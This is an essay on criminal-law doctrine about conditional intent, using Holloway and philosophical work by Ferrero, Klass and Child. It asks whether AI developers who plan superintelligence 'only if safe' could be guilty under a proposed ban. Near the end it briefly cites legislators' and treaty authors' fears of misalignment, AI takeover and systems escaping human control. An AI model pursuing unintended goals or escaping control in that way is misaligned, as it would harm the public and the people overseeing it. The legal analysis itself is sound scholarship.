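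The gunmen had relied on an older Mississippi case, Hairston v. State (1877). Hairston was moving a labourer's furniture off a plantation when the labourer's employer, claiming the labourer owed him money, grabbed Hairston's mules. Hairston drew a pistol and swore to shoot anyone who stopped them. The Mississippi court reversed his conviction for assault with intent to murder, stressing that he had a right to demand that the employer let go. The Illinois judges replied that the union men had no right to make anyone stop work at gunpoint, so they disregarded the demand and treated the threat as unconditional.

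Stevens drew what he called the core principle from cases like these. Someone who threatens a victim still has the forbidden intent if the victim can escape harm only by meeting "a condition the defendant has no right to impose". Waxman and colleagues quote an 1857 California judgment, People v. McMakin, that states this principle in nearly the same words. Stevens also cited the Model Penal Code, whose exception for harm-negating conditions did not help Holloway, because the surrender of the car was what Congress wanted to prevent.

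The principle about the right to impose a condition doesn't fit a developer well, because Developer A has a right to insist that its own products be safe. A prosecutor might answer that under a permanent ban Developer A has no right to build superintelligence on any terms, so a court should ignore its terms, just as the Illinois judges ignored the gunmen's demand. But those judges were refusing to let the gunmen benefit from an illegal threat, and Developer A isn't threatening anyone. The prosecutor would probably do better with Stevens's arguments about timing and purpose.

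Under the majority's reading, a carjacker who is only bluffing lacks the required intent, whether he has a toy pistol or a loaded gun he would never fire. The driver's fear is not enough. The prosecution must prove that the carjacker would at least have tried to kill or seriously harm the driver if that had been necessary to take the car.

### Scalia's appeal to ordinary English

Scalia also thought the case was easy, but he dissented. He argued that the word "intent" no more covers conditional intent than the word "lion" covers a sea lion. He cited a law dictionary that defined intent as a state of mind in which a person seeks to accomplish a result, and reasoned that one can hardly seek a result one hopes to avoid.

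Scalia argued mostly from everyday examples. Someone who has firmly decided to spend Christmas in Louisiana intends to go, even though they might die first. Someone who will go if the usual year-end bonus arrives can also say they "intend" to go. Scalia called this usage less precise but tolerable, because the bonus is reasonably likely and the traveller hopes for it. But nobody with a seriously ill friend says "I intend to go to his funeral next week". They say they will go if he dies. Scalia argued that the carjacker is in the same position, because he too has a plan for something he hopes won't happen.

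He then considered what would follow if conditional intent counted for every federal crime. Suppose a man buys a little cocaine for himself and tells his wife not to worry about the cost, because he could resell it in an emergency. He would be guilty of possessing drugs with intent to distribute them, even if he used all of it himself. Or suppose a Canadian in the United States enlists in the Canadian army, intending to fight in all of Canada's wars. It is a federal crime to enlist in the United States with intent to serve in armed hostility against it. The Canadian would be guilty of this crime for intending to fight the Americans if there were a war, even without expecting or wanting one.

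Stevens didn't respond to either example. He didn't need to, because he was interpreting one statute and could leave the others for later cases. Scalia objected to that too, saying judges would have to go through the federal offences one by one and decide, from slight evidence of what Congress wanted, which of them included conditional intent. A court would have to interpret a ban on superintelligence separately as well, and Holloway would influence its reading but not settle the question.

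Scalia worried that conditional intent would be too hard to prove. It is hard enough to establish what a defendant intended, and much harder to establish what he would have done if something he hoped to avoid had happened, since he may never have thought about it. Few prosecutors would have an accomplice as helpful as Lennon, so juries would be left in "would-a, could-a, should-a" land. Scalia also expected prosecutors to use the threat of conditional-intent charges to frighten defendants into plea bargains.

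Scalia also did not find the narrow reading absurd. A friend's father had died in a carjacking in which the thieves already had the car, and Scalia thought Congress might well have wanted to single out robbers who kill needlessly. If Congress had wanted to cover more, he argued, it could have made it a crime to take a car under threat of death or serious injury. The majority seems to have the better argument here, since Congress was trying to widen the law, though Scalia seems right about what "intent" means in conversation.

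His fallback argument was the rule of lenity, under which courts read a criminal statute in the defendant's favour if it remains ambiguous after interpretation. He cited a 1958 case in which a man had wounded two federal officers with one shotgun blast. The Court counted one assault instead of two because it could only guess which count Congress intended. Stevens answered in a footnote that lenity did not apply to Holloway's case, since it applies only when judges have used every available aid and "can make no more than a guess".

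Thomas (1999), in *François Holloway, aka Abdu Ali, Petitioner v. United States*, objected on narrower grounds in a single paragraph. Some states define intent to include conditional intent, but the federal criminal code has no such definition. Thomas accepted that there was some authority for the majority's usage, but did not think the tradition settled enough to presume that Congress knew of it. That objection would be weaker against a ban passed today, because Congress would be legislating after *Holloway*. Scalia's objection would keep more of its force, because he stressed that the carjacking law had created a new crime, whose words should have their normal meaning, and a ban on superintelligence would also create a new crime.

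### When the defendant hopes the condition will be met

Developer A wants its safety tests to succeed and pays researchers to make that happen. The firmest claim in Scalia's dissent, that "intent" never describes a plan that depends on something the person hopes won't happen, therefore doesn't apply to it. Developer A most resembles his example of the traveller waiting for a bonus. If it thinks its safety work is reasonably likely to succeed, then by Scalia's own account it can tolerably say that it intends to build superintelligence. The dissent would have overturned Holloway's carjacking convictions, but it may do little to show that Developer A lacks intent.

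He made the same distinction in a footnote, where he set aside two drug-purchase conspiracies that the government had cited, because the buyers had not wanted the drugs to be bad. At the oral argument, a justice accepted that someone who breaks into a house to steal a television is guilty of burglary even if the house has none, because the burglar hoped it would. A criminal law treatise that Waxman and colleagues quote also counts it as burglary when a man breaks into a house intending to rape a woman if he finds her at home alone, even though she is out. The two sides in Holloway disagreed less than the vote suggests about cases where the defendant wants the condition to come true.

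The dissent could still help Developer A. "Tolerable" is weak approval, and Scalia thought that the unqualified word "intent" does not usually describe a plan with real conditions. If a ban used the bare word, a judge who followed him might find it ambiguous and apply the rule of lenity. The rule would also suit a developer better than it suited Holloway. Waxman and colleagues argued that lenity mainly protects people whose conduct might otherwise seem innocent. Armed robbery does not fit that description, but training AI systems is ordinary commercial work. Under Stevens's test, however, lenity would apply only if judges could do no more than guess what the ban meant, and a legislature can prevent that with careful drafting.

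Now suppose that Developer A's managers put the chance of ever passing their own safety tests at one in twenty and carry on anyway. Scalia gave no example of a condition that someone hopes for but doesn't expect. In ordinary usage, the managers don't seem to intend to build superintelligence, just as a person who would buy a yacht after winning the lottery doesn't intend to buy one.

At the oral argument, however, one justice (a colleague's later remark suggests it was Scalia) treated long odds as a reason to convict. The justice considered a man who breaks into the house of a woman he doesn't know, hoping that she will consent to sex and planning to rape her if she won't. The justice put the odds of a refusal at 999 in 1,000 and was "perfectly willing" to say that the man had broken in with intent to rape. The Illinois judges had made a similar point in Connors, writing that an impossible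 condition is no condition.

Neither remark helps a prosecutor against the pessimistic managers, because the improbability that counts against the intruder counts in Developer A's favour. The intruder will commit rape if his hope fails, so the crime is almost certain when that hope is very unlikely to come true. Developer A will build superintelligence only if its hope comes true, so a small chance of that makes it unlikely ever to build it.

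On that reasoning, the developers most pessimistic about safety would have the best defence. This may be less perverse than it sounds, because a sincere pessimist is also the least likely to finish. But a low chance of success doesn't rule out intent. A gunman who shoots at someone half a kilometre away intends to kill them even if he expects to miss, because he is shooting in order to kill them. Developer A looks more like the gunman if its current work is directed at building superintelligence and making it safe. In that case it is seeking to accomplish a result, in the words of the definition Scalia used, even though its chance of success is one in twenty. Developer B, which is only waiting for the ban's conditions to be met, looks more like the lottery player.

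Keating told the justices that the Model Penal Code accepts conditional intent only if the person hopes for the condition or knows that it is highly probable. Barbara Underwood, for the government, replied that he was relying on a provision about background facts, such as whether the car had travelled between states. Stevens, writing for the majority, adopted a test that depends on what the carjacker would have done if the driver had resisted, regardless of how likely resistance was or whether the carjacker wanted it. Under that test, Developer A has a plan to build superintelligence if it proves safe, even if the developer doubts that it will. Developer A's better argument is that its condition, unlike Holloway's, removes the harm that the ban is meant to prevent.

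### Holloway in the appeals courts

Appeals courts still apply Stevens's test to carjackings. The Third Circuit (2025) repeated that prosecutors need only show that the defendant would at least have tried to harm the driver if that had been necessary to take the car. In *United States v. Ronald Centeno*, the defendant challenged an instruction on conditional intent but conceded that Holloway had decided the point against him. *United States v. Perry* confirms that a carjacker who means to kill the driver for reasons unrelated to the car is also guilty, provided he has formed that intent by the time he takes control of the car.

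Judges have limited the use of conditional intent mainly through the evidence they require. In April 2014 Kenneth Bailey fled from police in Durham, North Carolina, crashed his car, and ran bleeding into a McDonald's car park, where he offered to pay Devin Watkins for a lift. When Watkins refused, Bailey climbed into the back of his truck, pressed something "hard and cold" against his neck and told him to drive. Watkins thought he was about to die and jumped out. Nobody saw a weapon. A jury convicted Bailey of carjacking, but the Fourth Circuit ordered an acquittal.

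Davis (2016) wrote for a unanimous panel in *United States of America v. Kenneth Lee Bailey, Jr.* that Bailey's dangerous driving showed recklessness and desperation, but not a readiness to kill or seriously hurt Watkins at the moment he took the truck. The object at Watkins's neck was at most a bluff. Davis also thought the trial judge had given too much weight to Watkins's fear, since almost any robbery victim is afraid. Where courts had upheld convictions, the defendants had threatened people with real weapons, said they would hurt them, or physically attacked them. The Fourth Circuit (2022) has since repeated that list as the kind of evidence that supports finding intent.

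These cases all concern carjacking, so they show more about how to prove conditional intent than about which other offences it can satisfy. Even so, Bailey's case suggests how a prosecution of a developer might fail. Evidence that a company had been careless about safety could show that it was reckless, but would not by itself show that it planned to build superintelligence. A company that had no real programme and talked about superintelligence mainly to impress investors would be somewhat like the carjacker who is bluffing.

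A developer that does have a programme may be easier to convict than most carjackers. Scalia doubted that prosecutors would often find a witness like Lennon, who told the court what he would have done if things had gone differently. A company that publishes its safety condition provides some of that evidence itself. Read strictly, though, a promise to build superintelligence "only if it is safe" only rules out building an unsafe one, so prosecutors would still need other evidence, such as an internal schedule or budget, that the company meant to go ahead once its tests succeeded.

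## What a conditional intention is and what it is not

To have a conditional intention to build superintelligence, a company must have decided to build it if it proves safe, and not merely have promised never to build an unsafe one. Philosophers have described what such a decision involves in more detail than the courts have, and some criminal lawyers have used their work to ask whether conditional plans differ in any important way from other plans.

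In *Conditional Intentions* (2009), Ferrero says that someone who intends to act if a condition holds has already settled what to do if it does. For example, Maria might have a job offer in Lisbon and decide to take it if a school there offers her daughter a place. She could take the job without the school place, but she has not committed herself to that. Ferrero calls this kind of condition restrictive because it limits when the plan requires her to act.

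An enabling condition is something that must be true for a person to be able to act. Ferrero takes an example from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, in which Elvira vows to tear out her seducer's heart if she finds him and he does not return to her. Finding him is an enabling condition. Her intention to kill him doesn't depend on finding him, so she says "if I find him" only to warn her listeners that she may fail. Whether he returns is a restrictive condition, because she would spare him if he did, even if she were able to kill him.

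Ferrero argues that a conditional intention already constrains a person before its condition comes true. The company's lawyers in the imagined trial assumed otherwise when they argued that the company had not yet formed an intention at all. Ferrero follows the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as plans that organise a person's later thinking. People who intend something should take the steps they believe necessary for it, should not believe it impossible, and should be able to fit it together with their other plans. He argues that these requirements apply to Maria from the moment she decides. She has to apply to the school now, and she can't sign another two-year lease in Leeds. Her commitment is as firm as an unconditional one, though it covers fewer situations.

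Some conditional intentions require no action yet because there is nothing useful to do. Ferrero calls these "practically idle". They look inactive to others, but the person has still decided what to do if the condition is met.

### Similar states of mind

Maria would be undecided if she thought taking the job looked best given a school place, but wanted to sleep on it. A company would also be undecided if its staff had recommended building superintelligence once the tests went well, but its board had postponed the vote. Ferrero says people in such cases have suspended their reasoning and do not yet intend anything. The criminal law scholar John Child (2017), in *Understanding Ulterior Mens Rea*, likewise treats serious consideration of alternatives as a sign that someone has not decided. He accepts that someone who has decided may still have tentative second thoughts, since most people know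 they can revisit a decision.

Keeping an option open is harder to tell apart from a conditional intention, because both call for preparation. Maria might renew her passport and ask the firm for another month so that she can choose either way in June. A company might lease a data centre big enough for a superintelligence and leave the choice to next year's board. Ferrero's account implies a useful test, which is whether anything would remain to be decided once the condition came true. If the school offers a place and Maria still has to make up her mind, she was keeping an option open, but if she only has to accept the job, she had a conditional intention. A prosecutor could not tell from the data centre lease which of the two the company had.

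People can also predict what they will do without intending it. Maria may have decided to refuse the job but know that she would probably give in if the firm doubled the salary. A chief executive whose company has ruled out superintelligence might tell a colleague that the board would change its mind within a week if a rival came close. Ferrero points out that "I will do it if that happens" can report a present intention or forecast a future one. An email saying "if they get close, we'll build it" would therefore be ambiguous evidence of intent.

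Wishing for something does not commit a person to planning for it. Maria might say she would love to live by the sea if she had enough money, but never look at a flat. The founder of a small AI company might also say they would love to build a superintelligence to cure ageing if somebody else solved the safety problem, but assign no staff to it and make no plans. Klass (2009), in *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, suggests that an attitude is at most a wish or desire if it puts no pressure on a person to bring something about in any possible future.

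A bluffer states a conditional intention that they do not have. Maria is bluffing if she tells her boss that she will leave unless she gets a rise, but has no plan to go. So is a company that tells ministers it will build superintelligence abroad unless they soften the ban, but has no plan to do so. As with the bluffing carjacker in *Holloway*, making the threat does not by itself mean that the speaker has the intent.

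### "If", "only if" and "if and only if"

Klass, a contract scholar, distinguishes three kinds of conditional plan that people tend to confuse in ordinary speech. His main example is Jones, a coffee-shop owner who may expand into the building next door. She might intend to expand if a cinema opens down the street, without having decided what to do if it doesn't. She might intend to buy the building only if her architect finds it suitable, but remain free to turn it down even then. Or she might intend to expand if she gets a loan and not to expand if she doesn't, which logicians express as "if and only if". For a developer with a safety condition, the three plans look like this:

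| The company intends to build superintelligence | What it has decided if its tests show safety | What it has decided if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| if it is safe | Build it | Nothing yet |
| only if it is safe | Nothing yet | Don't build it |
| if and only if it is safe | Build it | Don't build it |

Developers that publish conditions, such as Meta, tend to use the words in the second row. Klass reports that Ferrero, in correspondence, doubted whether an "only if" plan is an intention at all, or only a limit on later decisions. Klass would still call it an intention, but he thinks the dispute is partly about how to use the word, and he agrees that such a plan leaves open what the person will do when the condition holds. An offence of acting "with intent to develop superintelligence" should require more than an "only if" plan.

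In conversation, though, people often mean more than they literally say. Klass notes that when Jones tells her manager she will expand if she gets a loan, the manager will reasonably understand that she won't expand without one. Similarly, a company that says "only if it is safe" while recruiting hundreds of people to work on superintelligence would probably convey that it will go ahead if the tests succeed, and the recruitment is better evidence of that than the sentence.

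Klass and Ferrero disagree about what happens when the condition fails. Ferrero considers a nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if the patient is still alive. In formal logic, "if the patient is alive, the nurse changes the dressing" is true whenever the patient is dead, so the nurse could apparently carry out the intention by killing the patient. Ferrero therefore rejects the logical reading. On Ferrero's account, the nurse can carry out the intention only by changing a living patient's dressing, and the intention becomes moot if the patient dies. Klass replies that the logical reading correctly identifies which plans a conditional intention rules out, and that the oddity comes from a person's other aims. He imagines a loving niece who plans to visit Paris if she inherits her rich uncle's money, yet does everything she can to keep him alive. She can rationally try to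 prevent the condition from being met.

Klass's reading is useful for developers because it shows that someone can have a conditional intention whether or not they want the condition to hold. A company might be bound by contract to build superintelligence if its safety tests succeeded, yet be underfunding its safety team in the hope that the tests never succeed. Developer A does the opposite, paying researchers to make the tests succeed. It therefore has a second intention, to make superintelligence safe enough to build, which does not depend on any test result, and prosecutors would want to prove both intentions.

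### Whether every intention is conditional

People rarely intend to do something regardless of what happens. In *Don Giovanni*, the servant Leporello declares that he must leave his master whatever the consequences, but he agrees to stay for four gold pieces. Ferrero concludes that nearly all intentions are conditional, even when people express them without an "if".

Child applies the same idea to criminal law. When an offence such as attempt or conspiracy requires an intention about future conduct, he argues, that intention is always conditional. One robber explicitly plans to rob a shop only if she can't pay her rent. Another mentions no condition but would admit, if asked, that she would go home if police had surrounded the shop. Child thinks courts have gone wrong by treating the first robber as a special problem, because he sees both intentions as conditional.

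English law shows the problem he has in mind. In *Husseyn* (1978), the Court of Appeal said that someone who means to steal only if he finds something worth stealing has no "present intention to steal". Almost any opportunistic thief fits that description. The court soon limited the ruling's effect in two burglary cases, and Parliament then allowed convictions for attempting impossible crimes, so a thief who reaches into an empty bag can be guilty of attempted theft.

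Child and Hunt (2021), in *Beyond the Present-Fault Paradigm*, trace such problems to definitions designed for present conduct. Lawyers usually define intending a result as acting to bring it about, or acting in the knowledge that it will follow. A burglar climbing through a window can't be said to cause the later theft by climbing, because he still has to choose to take something, and he can't know for certain that he will. Child and Hunt want separate definitions for intentions about later conduct, which they point out the Model Penal Code does not provide. A ban that punished training a system "with intent to develop superintelligence" would have the same problem, since years and many further decisions may separate the training run from the superintelligence.

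Gillessen (2016), in *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention*, makes what is probably the best objection to the claim that all intentions are conditional. Suppose Schmidt intends to go to the theatre at seven. He doesn't intend to go if an earthquake has devastated the city by then, so philosophers such as Ferrero infer that his intention must contain hidden conditions. Gillessen replies that if a plain intention to go meant an intention to go no matter what, Schmidt would be entitled to reason from "I intend to go" to "I intend to go even if there has been an earthquake". He isn't entitled to reason that way, so his plain intention doesn't include going after an earthquake, and no hidden condition is needed to exclude that case.

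On this view, Child's second robber has an ordinary, unconditional intention to rob the shop, and her willingness to leave if the police are there is just a fact about when she would drop that intention. This seems closer to how people talk, but it does not help her in court, because she intends to rob the shop under either description.

### Conditions that affect planning

Klass argues that conditional and unconditional intentions differ in kind, and that the difference lies in how people plan. He starts from the same puzzle as Child, which is that if "I intend to go to the faculty meeting" implicitly allows for cancellations and emergencies, it may seem no different in kind from "I intend to go if I finish preparing my class".

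Jones intends to buy the building next door if she gets a construction loan. She also wouldn't buy it if a Starbucks were about to open across the street, but she assumes for planning purposes that this won't happen. Klass calls the loan a foreground condition, because Jones treats it as an open question, and the absence of a Starbucks a background condition, because she takes it for granted. Nobody would say Jones has changed her mind if the bank refuses the loan and she doesn't buy, but they probably would if a Starbucks opens and she pulls out.

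The likelihood of her buying the building can't explain this difference. To adapt Klass's arithmetic to a developer, suppose a company has a 0.05 chance of passing its safety tests and, if it passes, a 0.8 chance of completing a superintelligence. The chance that it ever builds one is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. The same multiplication works for conditions the company ignores, such as no earthquake destroying its data centre. A foreground condition differs in how it affects behaviour in the meantime. A company that treats the tests as an open question can sensibly plan for failure too, and has less reason to spend heavily on the final stage, while one that takes success for granted will plan as if it had no safety condition.

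Being aware of a condition is not enough to put it in the foreground. Klass criticises Kenneth Campbell's earlier theory that an intention is conditional only on things that have occurred to the person. Jones might realise over lunch that she would drop the purchase if someone offered her a million dollars to open a skydiving school, and then go back to work exactly as before. A safety condition on a company's website could have just as little practical effect if nobody had budgeted for a failed test or chosen other work for the staff.

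A Hawaiian case that Klass discusses, *Chung v. Kaonohi Center*, shows how conduct can reveal a foreground condition. In January 1972, the owners of an unfinished shopping mall signed a ten-year lease with a couple of food sellers, who then ordered equipment and hired chefs. The owners kept offering the space to other people and eventually let it to one of them. Their negotiations were strong evidence that they had always meant to honour the lease only if nothing better came along. In a developer's case, prosecutors and defence lawyers could look for similar evidence of what the company was preparing for.

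Klass was writing about fraudulent promises in contract law, so his distinction does not by itself determine who is guilty of a crime. Yaffe (2004), in *Conditional Intent and Mens Rea*, addresses criminal guilt, starting from the fact that intent can change a prison sentence by years. According to Klass, Yaffe argues that the line for criminal liability does not match the line between foreground and background conditions. The carjackers in *Holloway* illustrate why it might not, since they treated a driver's resistance as an open possibility and were still guilty.

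Bratman and Yaffe also differ over people who stop preparing because success looks too unlikely. Bratman would say such a person should give up the intention. In a passage Klass quotes, Yaffe thinks the person can still have a conditional intention that calls for preparation, but has a stronger reason not to waste the effort. On Yaffe's view, a company that shelved its superintelligence programme as hopeless might still conditionally intend to build superintelligence. Klass agrees, provided the company still treats success as a live possibility in its other plans.

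Child gives very little weight to how unlikely the condition is. Child rightly points out that if someone planned to kill a person after winning the lottery twice, then won twice and carried out the killing, nobody would treat the odds as mitigation. But by the time of the killing the murderer has an ordinary intention to kill, so we can learn little from the example about what they intended when they bought the first ticket. For cases where the condition is never met, Child suggests that prosecutors' discretion may be important.

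### Whether the word "conditional" excuses anybody

If Child is right that all intentions are conditional, a developer gains nothing by showing that its intention was conditional, because the same is true of every burglar and conspirator. This objection defeats the simplest defence, that a conditional intention isn't really an intention. Rejecting Child's thesis wouldn't save that defence. Gillessen shows at most that some intentions are unconditional, which doesn't refute Ferrero's argument that conditional intentions are full commitments.

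Conditions can still matter even if every plan has them, just as the terms of a contract matter even though every contract has terms. A court could accept that all plans have conditions and still apply the Model Penal Code's test of whether this particular condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. A developer could also argue that it had made no decision to build superintelligence, conditional or otherwise. Neither argument requires conditional intentions to be a special kind of intention.

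The legal scholars Alexander and Kessler took a more drastic view in a 1997 article, which Child cites as arguing, in effect, for abolishing offence elements based on intentions about future conduct. A legislature that agreed with them could not make its ban depend on what a developer planned to build, though it could still limit training runs or punish recklessness.

### "If it is safe" and "a safe one"

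"I will eat these mushrooms if they are edible" and "I am going to pick some edible mushrooms" are different plans. Someone with the first plan has some mushrooms and will throw them away if they turn out to be poisonous. Someone with the second is committed to finding edible ones and will keep looking until they do.

The same difference separates "we will build superintelligence if it is safe" from "we will build a safe superintelligence". In the first sentence, safety is a condition, and if that condition isn't met, the company stops without having failed to carry out its plan. In the second, which is close to how Safe Superintelligence Inc. describes its product, safety is part of the goal. A company with that goal has to take the steps needed to make superintelligence safe, and if its first design proves dangerous, it has a reason to try another.

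Ferrero distinguishes conditions that restrict a plan from conditions that merely enable it. Ferrero doesn't discuss AI, but the application seems straightforward. If a company wants any superintelligence, it could build an unsafe one, so "if it can be made safe" restricts its plan. But a company that wants only a safe superintelligence can't get one unless safety is achievable, so for that company the condition is merely enabling. It is pursuing its goal unconditionally and warning that it may fail, like Elvira, who will kill Don Giovanni if she finds him.

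Under a ban on all superintelligence, safe or not, a company therefore seems to have a weaker defence when safety is part of its goal than when safety is a condition. The company might reply that it intends only a *safe* superintelligence, and that the law can't separate "superintelligence" from "safe". This reply has some force, because intending a thing doesn't mean intending everything it implies. As Gillessen observes, a philanthropist who intends to end world poverty doesn't intend that there be poverty. But poverty already exists when the philanthropist sets out to end it, whereas a company can produce a safe superintelligence only by producing a superintelligence. By the ordinary rule that people who intend an end should intend the necessary means, the company also intends to produce a superintelligence.

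A company's managers may also build a system because they believe it will be safe. Safety is then a reason for building, but neither a condition nor part of the goal. Child quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who observed that in such cases "the existence of the intention is conditioned by my beliefs", while the intention itself has no "if" in it. Philosophers disagree about how far to separate an intention's content from the reasons for it. Kirk Ludwig argues against reading people's reasons into the content of their intentions. Ferrero, in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*, prefers to define conditional intentions formally rather than by reference to reasons, though he accepts that the conditions bear on whether an intention is reasonable. Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely fits Davidson's account well, because it describes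 what would make the company abandon its present course.

### Starting conditions and stopping conditions

One family will set off for the coast if the rain stops. Another has already driven sixty miles towards the coast and will turn back if the road floods. Both will reach the sea only if the weather is tolerable, but the second family is already trying to get there.

Criminal liability depends on what someone did and what they were aiming at when they did it, so the difference between a condition for starting work and a condition for stopping it matters more than the similarity of the two plans. A company with a starting condition, such as "we will begin work on superintelligence once scientists agree that it can be done safely", may have a conditional intention but no relevant conduct, whereas a company with a stopping condition is already doing the work.

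Ferrero describes what happens once someone believes a condition has been met. In Mozart's opera, Masetto plans to beat Don Giovanni if he tries to seduce Zerlina, Masetto's fiancée. Once Masetto believes this has happened, he stops thinking about the "if" and goes looking for Don Giovanni. The condition still applies, because he ought to call off the beating if he learns he was mistaken, but until then he acts just as he would with an unconditional plan. A company that assumes its work is safe until a test shows otherwise is in much the same position, as is Child's robber who will leave if she sees the police.

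Some stopping conditions are stronger than this. A company could divide its programme into stages, require a successful test before each one, and decide in advance what its staff will do if a test fails. Each stage would then have a starting condition, and the company would be treating success as an open question. This would make it much easier to believe that the company had not yet decided to build superintelligence. But if it was working on the early stages in order to reach the last one, it would still have a conditional intention to build it.

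### What Developers A, B and C intend

Developer A has a conditional intention to build superintelligence. Its announced condition uses the words "only if", but A is already working towards superintelligence and will finish if its tests show the result to be safe, so it has decided what to do in both cases. The condition applies only to finishing the work. A's intention to do its present research, and to make superintelligence safe enough to finish, does not depend on any future test. If A's managers describe their aim as a safe superintelligence, prosecutors could argue that even A's intention to build one is unconditional.

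Developer B also has a conditional intention, assuming it has decided to build superintelligence once the conditions for lifting the ban are met. If it only likes the idea, it has a wish. B's condition is in effect legal permission. The condition is restrictive because it rules out every case in which building would be illegal, and B could otherwise break the law and build superintelligence sooner. Until the ban lifts, B's intention may have no practical effect. If the ban has no end date, the intention could still apply because a legislature can repeal the ban, but B would have no date to plan for.

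Developer C may have no intention to build superintelligence, conditional or otherwise. It knows that its systems could be steps towards superintelligence, but knowing this is different from having decided to build it. Buying more chips than its current products need would show at most that C was keeping its options open. Even a confident internal forecast that C would build superintelligence would be a prediction rather than an intention. But a board resolution to start building as soon as a model reached a particular test score would be a conditional intention, and C would then be in much the same position as Developer A.

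## Whether "only if safe" removes the harm a ban is meant to prevent

Developer A intends to build superintelligence if its tests show that the result is safe. After Holloway, it can't expect an acquittal merely because its intent is conditional, but it can still argue that its condition differs in kind from a carjacker's. Congress wanted to prevent carjackers from shooting drivers who resist, whereas a legislature that bans superintelligence may not want to prevent a safe one. If it doesn't, Developer A has a defense under the Model Penal Code.

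### The Model Penal Code's exception

Under section 2.02(6) of the Code, if an offence requires a particular purpose, a conditional purpose is normally enough "unless the condition negatives the harm or evil" that the legislature created the offence to prevent. "Negatives" here means cancels or rules out. In their brief for the government in Holloway, Waxman and colleagues write that the drafters thought they were restating existing law, and they give the standard examples.

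According to the Code's official commentary, a defendant charged with assault with intent to rape lacks that intent if he meant to have sex only with the woman's consent, though he may still be guilty of the assault. The commentary specifies a "mature" victim, presumably because a child's consent makes no legal difference.

The other examples come from a treatise by LaFave and Scott. Someone who takes a coat that may be a neighbour's, intending to keep it only if it turns out to be their own, does not commit theft. They do commit theft if they know the coat is the neighbour's and intend to return it only if they inherit some money, even if they inherit the money the next day.

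A simple way to apply the exception is to imagine that the condition has come true and the person has done what they planned, and check whether the harm has occurred. There has been no rape if the woman has consented, and the neighbour has lost nothing if the coat was the person's own. But the person hoping for an inheritance plans to keep the coat if no money arrives, and the neighbour would then have lost a coat. Holloway also falls outside the exception, because once a driver has refused and the accomplice has fired, the driver is dead or badly hurt.

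Judges in the carjacking cases applied the exception by asking what happens when the violence turns out to be unnecessary. In United States v. Anderson (1997), which Waxman and colleagues quote, the Third Circuit considered three harms that Congress might have had in mind: the theft of cars, the threat of death or injury to get one, and death or injury itself. It held that a driver's surrender of the car removed none of them. That is plainly right about theft and threats but doubtful about death and injury, since a driver who hands over the keys usually isn't shot. In Holloway, Stevens dealt with the exception in one sentence of a footnote, calling the surrender of the car "the precise evil that Congress wanted to prevent".

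A defendant should probably have to pass both tests. The harm must be absent both if the condition is met and the plan goes ahead, and if the condition fails and the defendant abandons the plan. Someone who will keep a coat only if it is theirs passes both. For Developer A, a court would have to look for the harm both in a finished superintelligence that has passed its safety tests and in a project that A abandoned after years of work on something that turned out to be dangerous.

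### The exception in federal courts

Congress has never enacted section 2.02(6), although Thomas noted in his dissent that Delaware, Hawaii and Pennsylvania have general provisions on conditional intent. In Holloway, Stevens quoted the Code in a footnote, only as further support. A federal judge trying a developer would therefore be free to ignore the exception.

A judge seems unlikely to ignore the condition "only if safe" completely. The government itself told the Supreme Court in Holloway that there are "limited circumstances" in which a condition defeats liability. Justice Stevens quoted the exception and explained why it didn't help Holloway. Once "intent" includes conditional intent, courts need such a limit, because otherwise someone who intends to keep a coat only if it is their own would be a thief.

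A bigger problem for developers is that the exception applies only to offences that require a purpose. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as introduced, the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A prosecutor who charged Developer A with recklessness would not have to prove that it aimed at superintelligence, so the exception would not apply. A's safety condition would matter only as evidence of how much risk it had taken. The British draft also has a reckless offence. The defence that follows therefore helps only against a charge that requires a purpose.

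### The developer's defence

Developer A's lawyers could set out their argument like this:

1. The ban exists to prevent unsafe superintelligence.
2. Developer A will build superintelligence only if it is safe.
3. So if A ever carries out its plan, the harm that the ban exists to prevent will be absent, and A's purpose is not the forbidden one.

We would need evidence that A really has such a plan, and A might not be able to tell a safe superintelligence from an unsafe one. If we assume for now that A is sincere and that its tests are never wrong, the argument depends on the claim about what the ban is for.

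It also depends on how much of the harm a condition has to remove. The word "negatives" suggests that removing part of it isn't enough. A thief who steals only insured cars spares the owners most of their financial loss, but they still lose their cars, and no court would let the thief off. If a ban has several aims, Developer A will presumably have to show that its condition meets all of them, or at least the main one. *Anderson* leaves this open. The Third Circuit found that the carjacker's condition removed none of the three harms, so it didn't have to decide whether removing one would have been enough.

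### What a ban might be for

Much of what the sponsors have said supports Developer A. In the announcement of the American bill, Sanders promised to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar called for a ban on systems "too powerful to control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Later that month, Sanders asked whether anybody wants a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Scher and colleagues likewise say they propose their treaty mainly because they fear misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend) and an AI takeover.

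If loss of control is the only harm, Developer A's condition rules it out almost as well as requiring consent rules out rape. A finishes building a superintelligence only if A can reliably control it, in which case humanity keeps control.

But a ban might also be meant to stop companies from making this decision without the public. Sanders said in the same announcement that the future of humanity could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and that people in America and throughout the world must determine it. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for strong public support as well as scientific consensus. This concern remains even if the system is safe. A surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused surgery wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. In the commentary's example, the man's plan depends on the consent of the person the law protects, whereas Developer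 A's plan depends only on whether A is satisfied with its own tests. Casar seems to have had a similar concern when, according to Roll Call, he complained to reporters that AI companies were choosing for themselves how much risk to accept, which "is not how this works in any other industry".

Developer A might answer that inventors don't normally need the public's permission, and that Sanders was only explaining why control matters to everybody. The press release can be read that way, but the Statement can't, because it lists public support as a separate condition.

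Some objections to superintelligence would apply even if it never disobeyed anyone. Scher and colleagues warn that rapid automation could destabilise economies, and that surveillance, propaganda and AI policing could concentrate power to an extreme degree. Sanders told reporters that AI could endanger democratic institutions and the global financial system. According to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the findings in his March bill on data centres include Elon Musk's prediction that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and Amodei's warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

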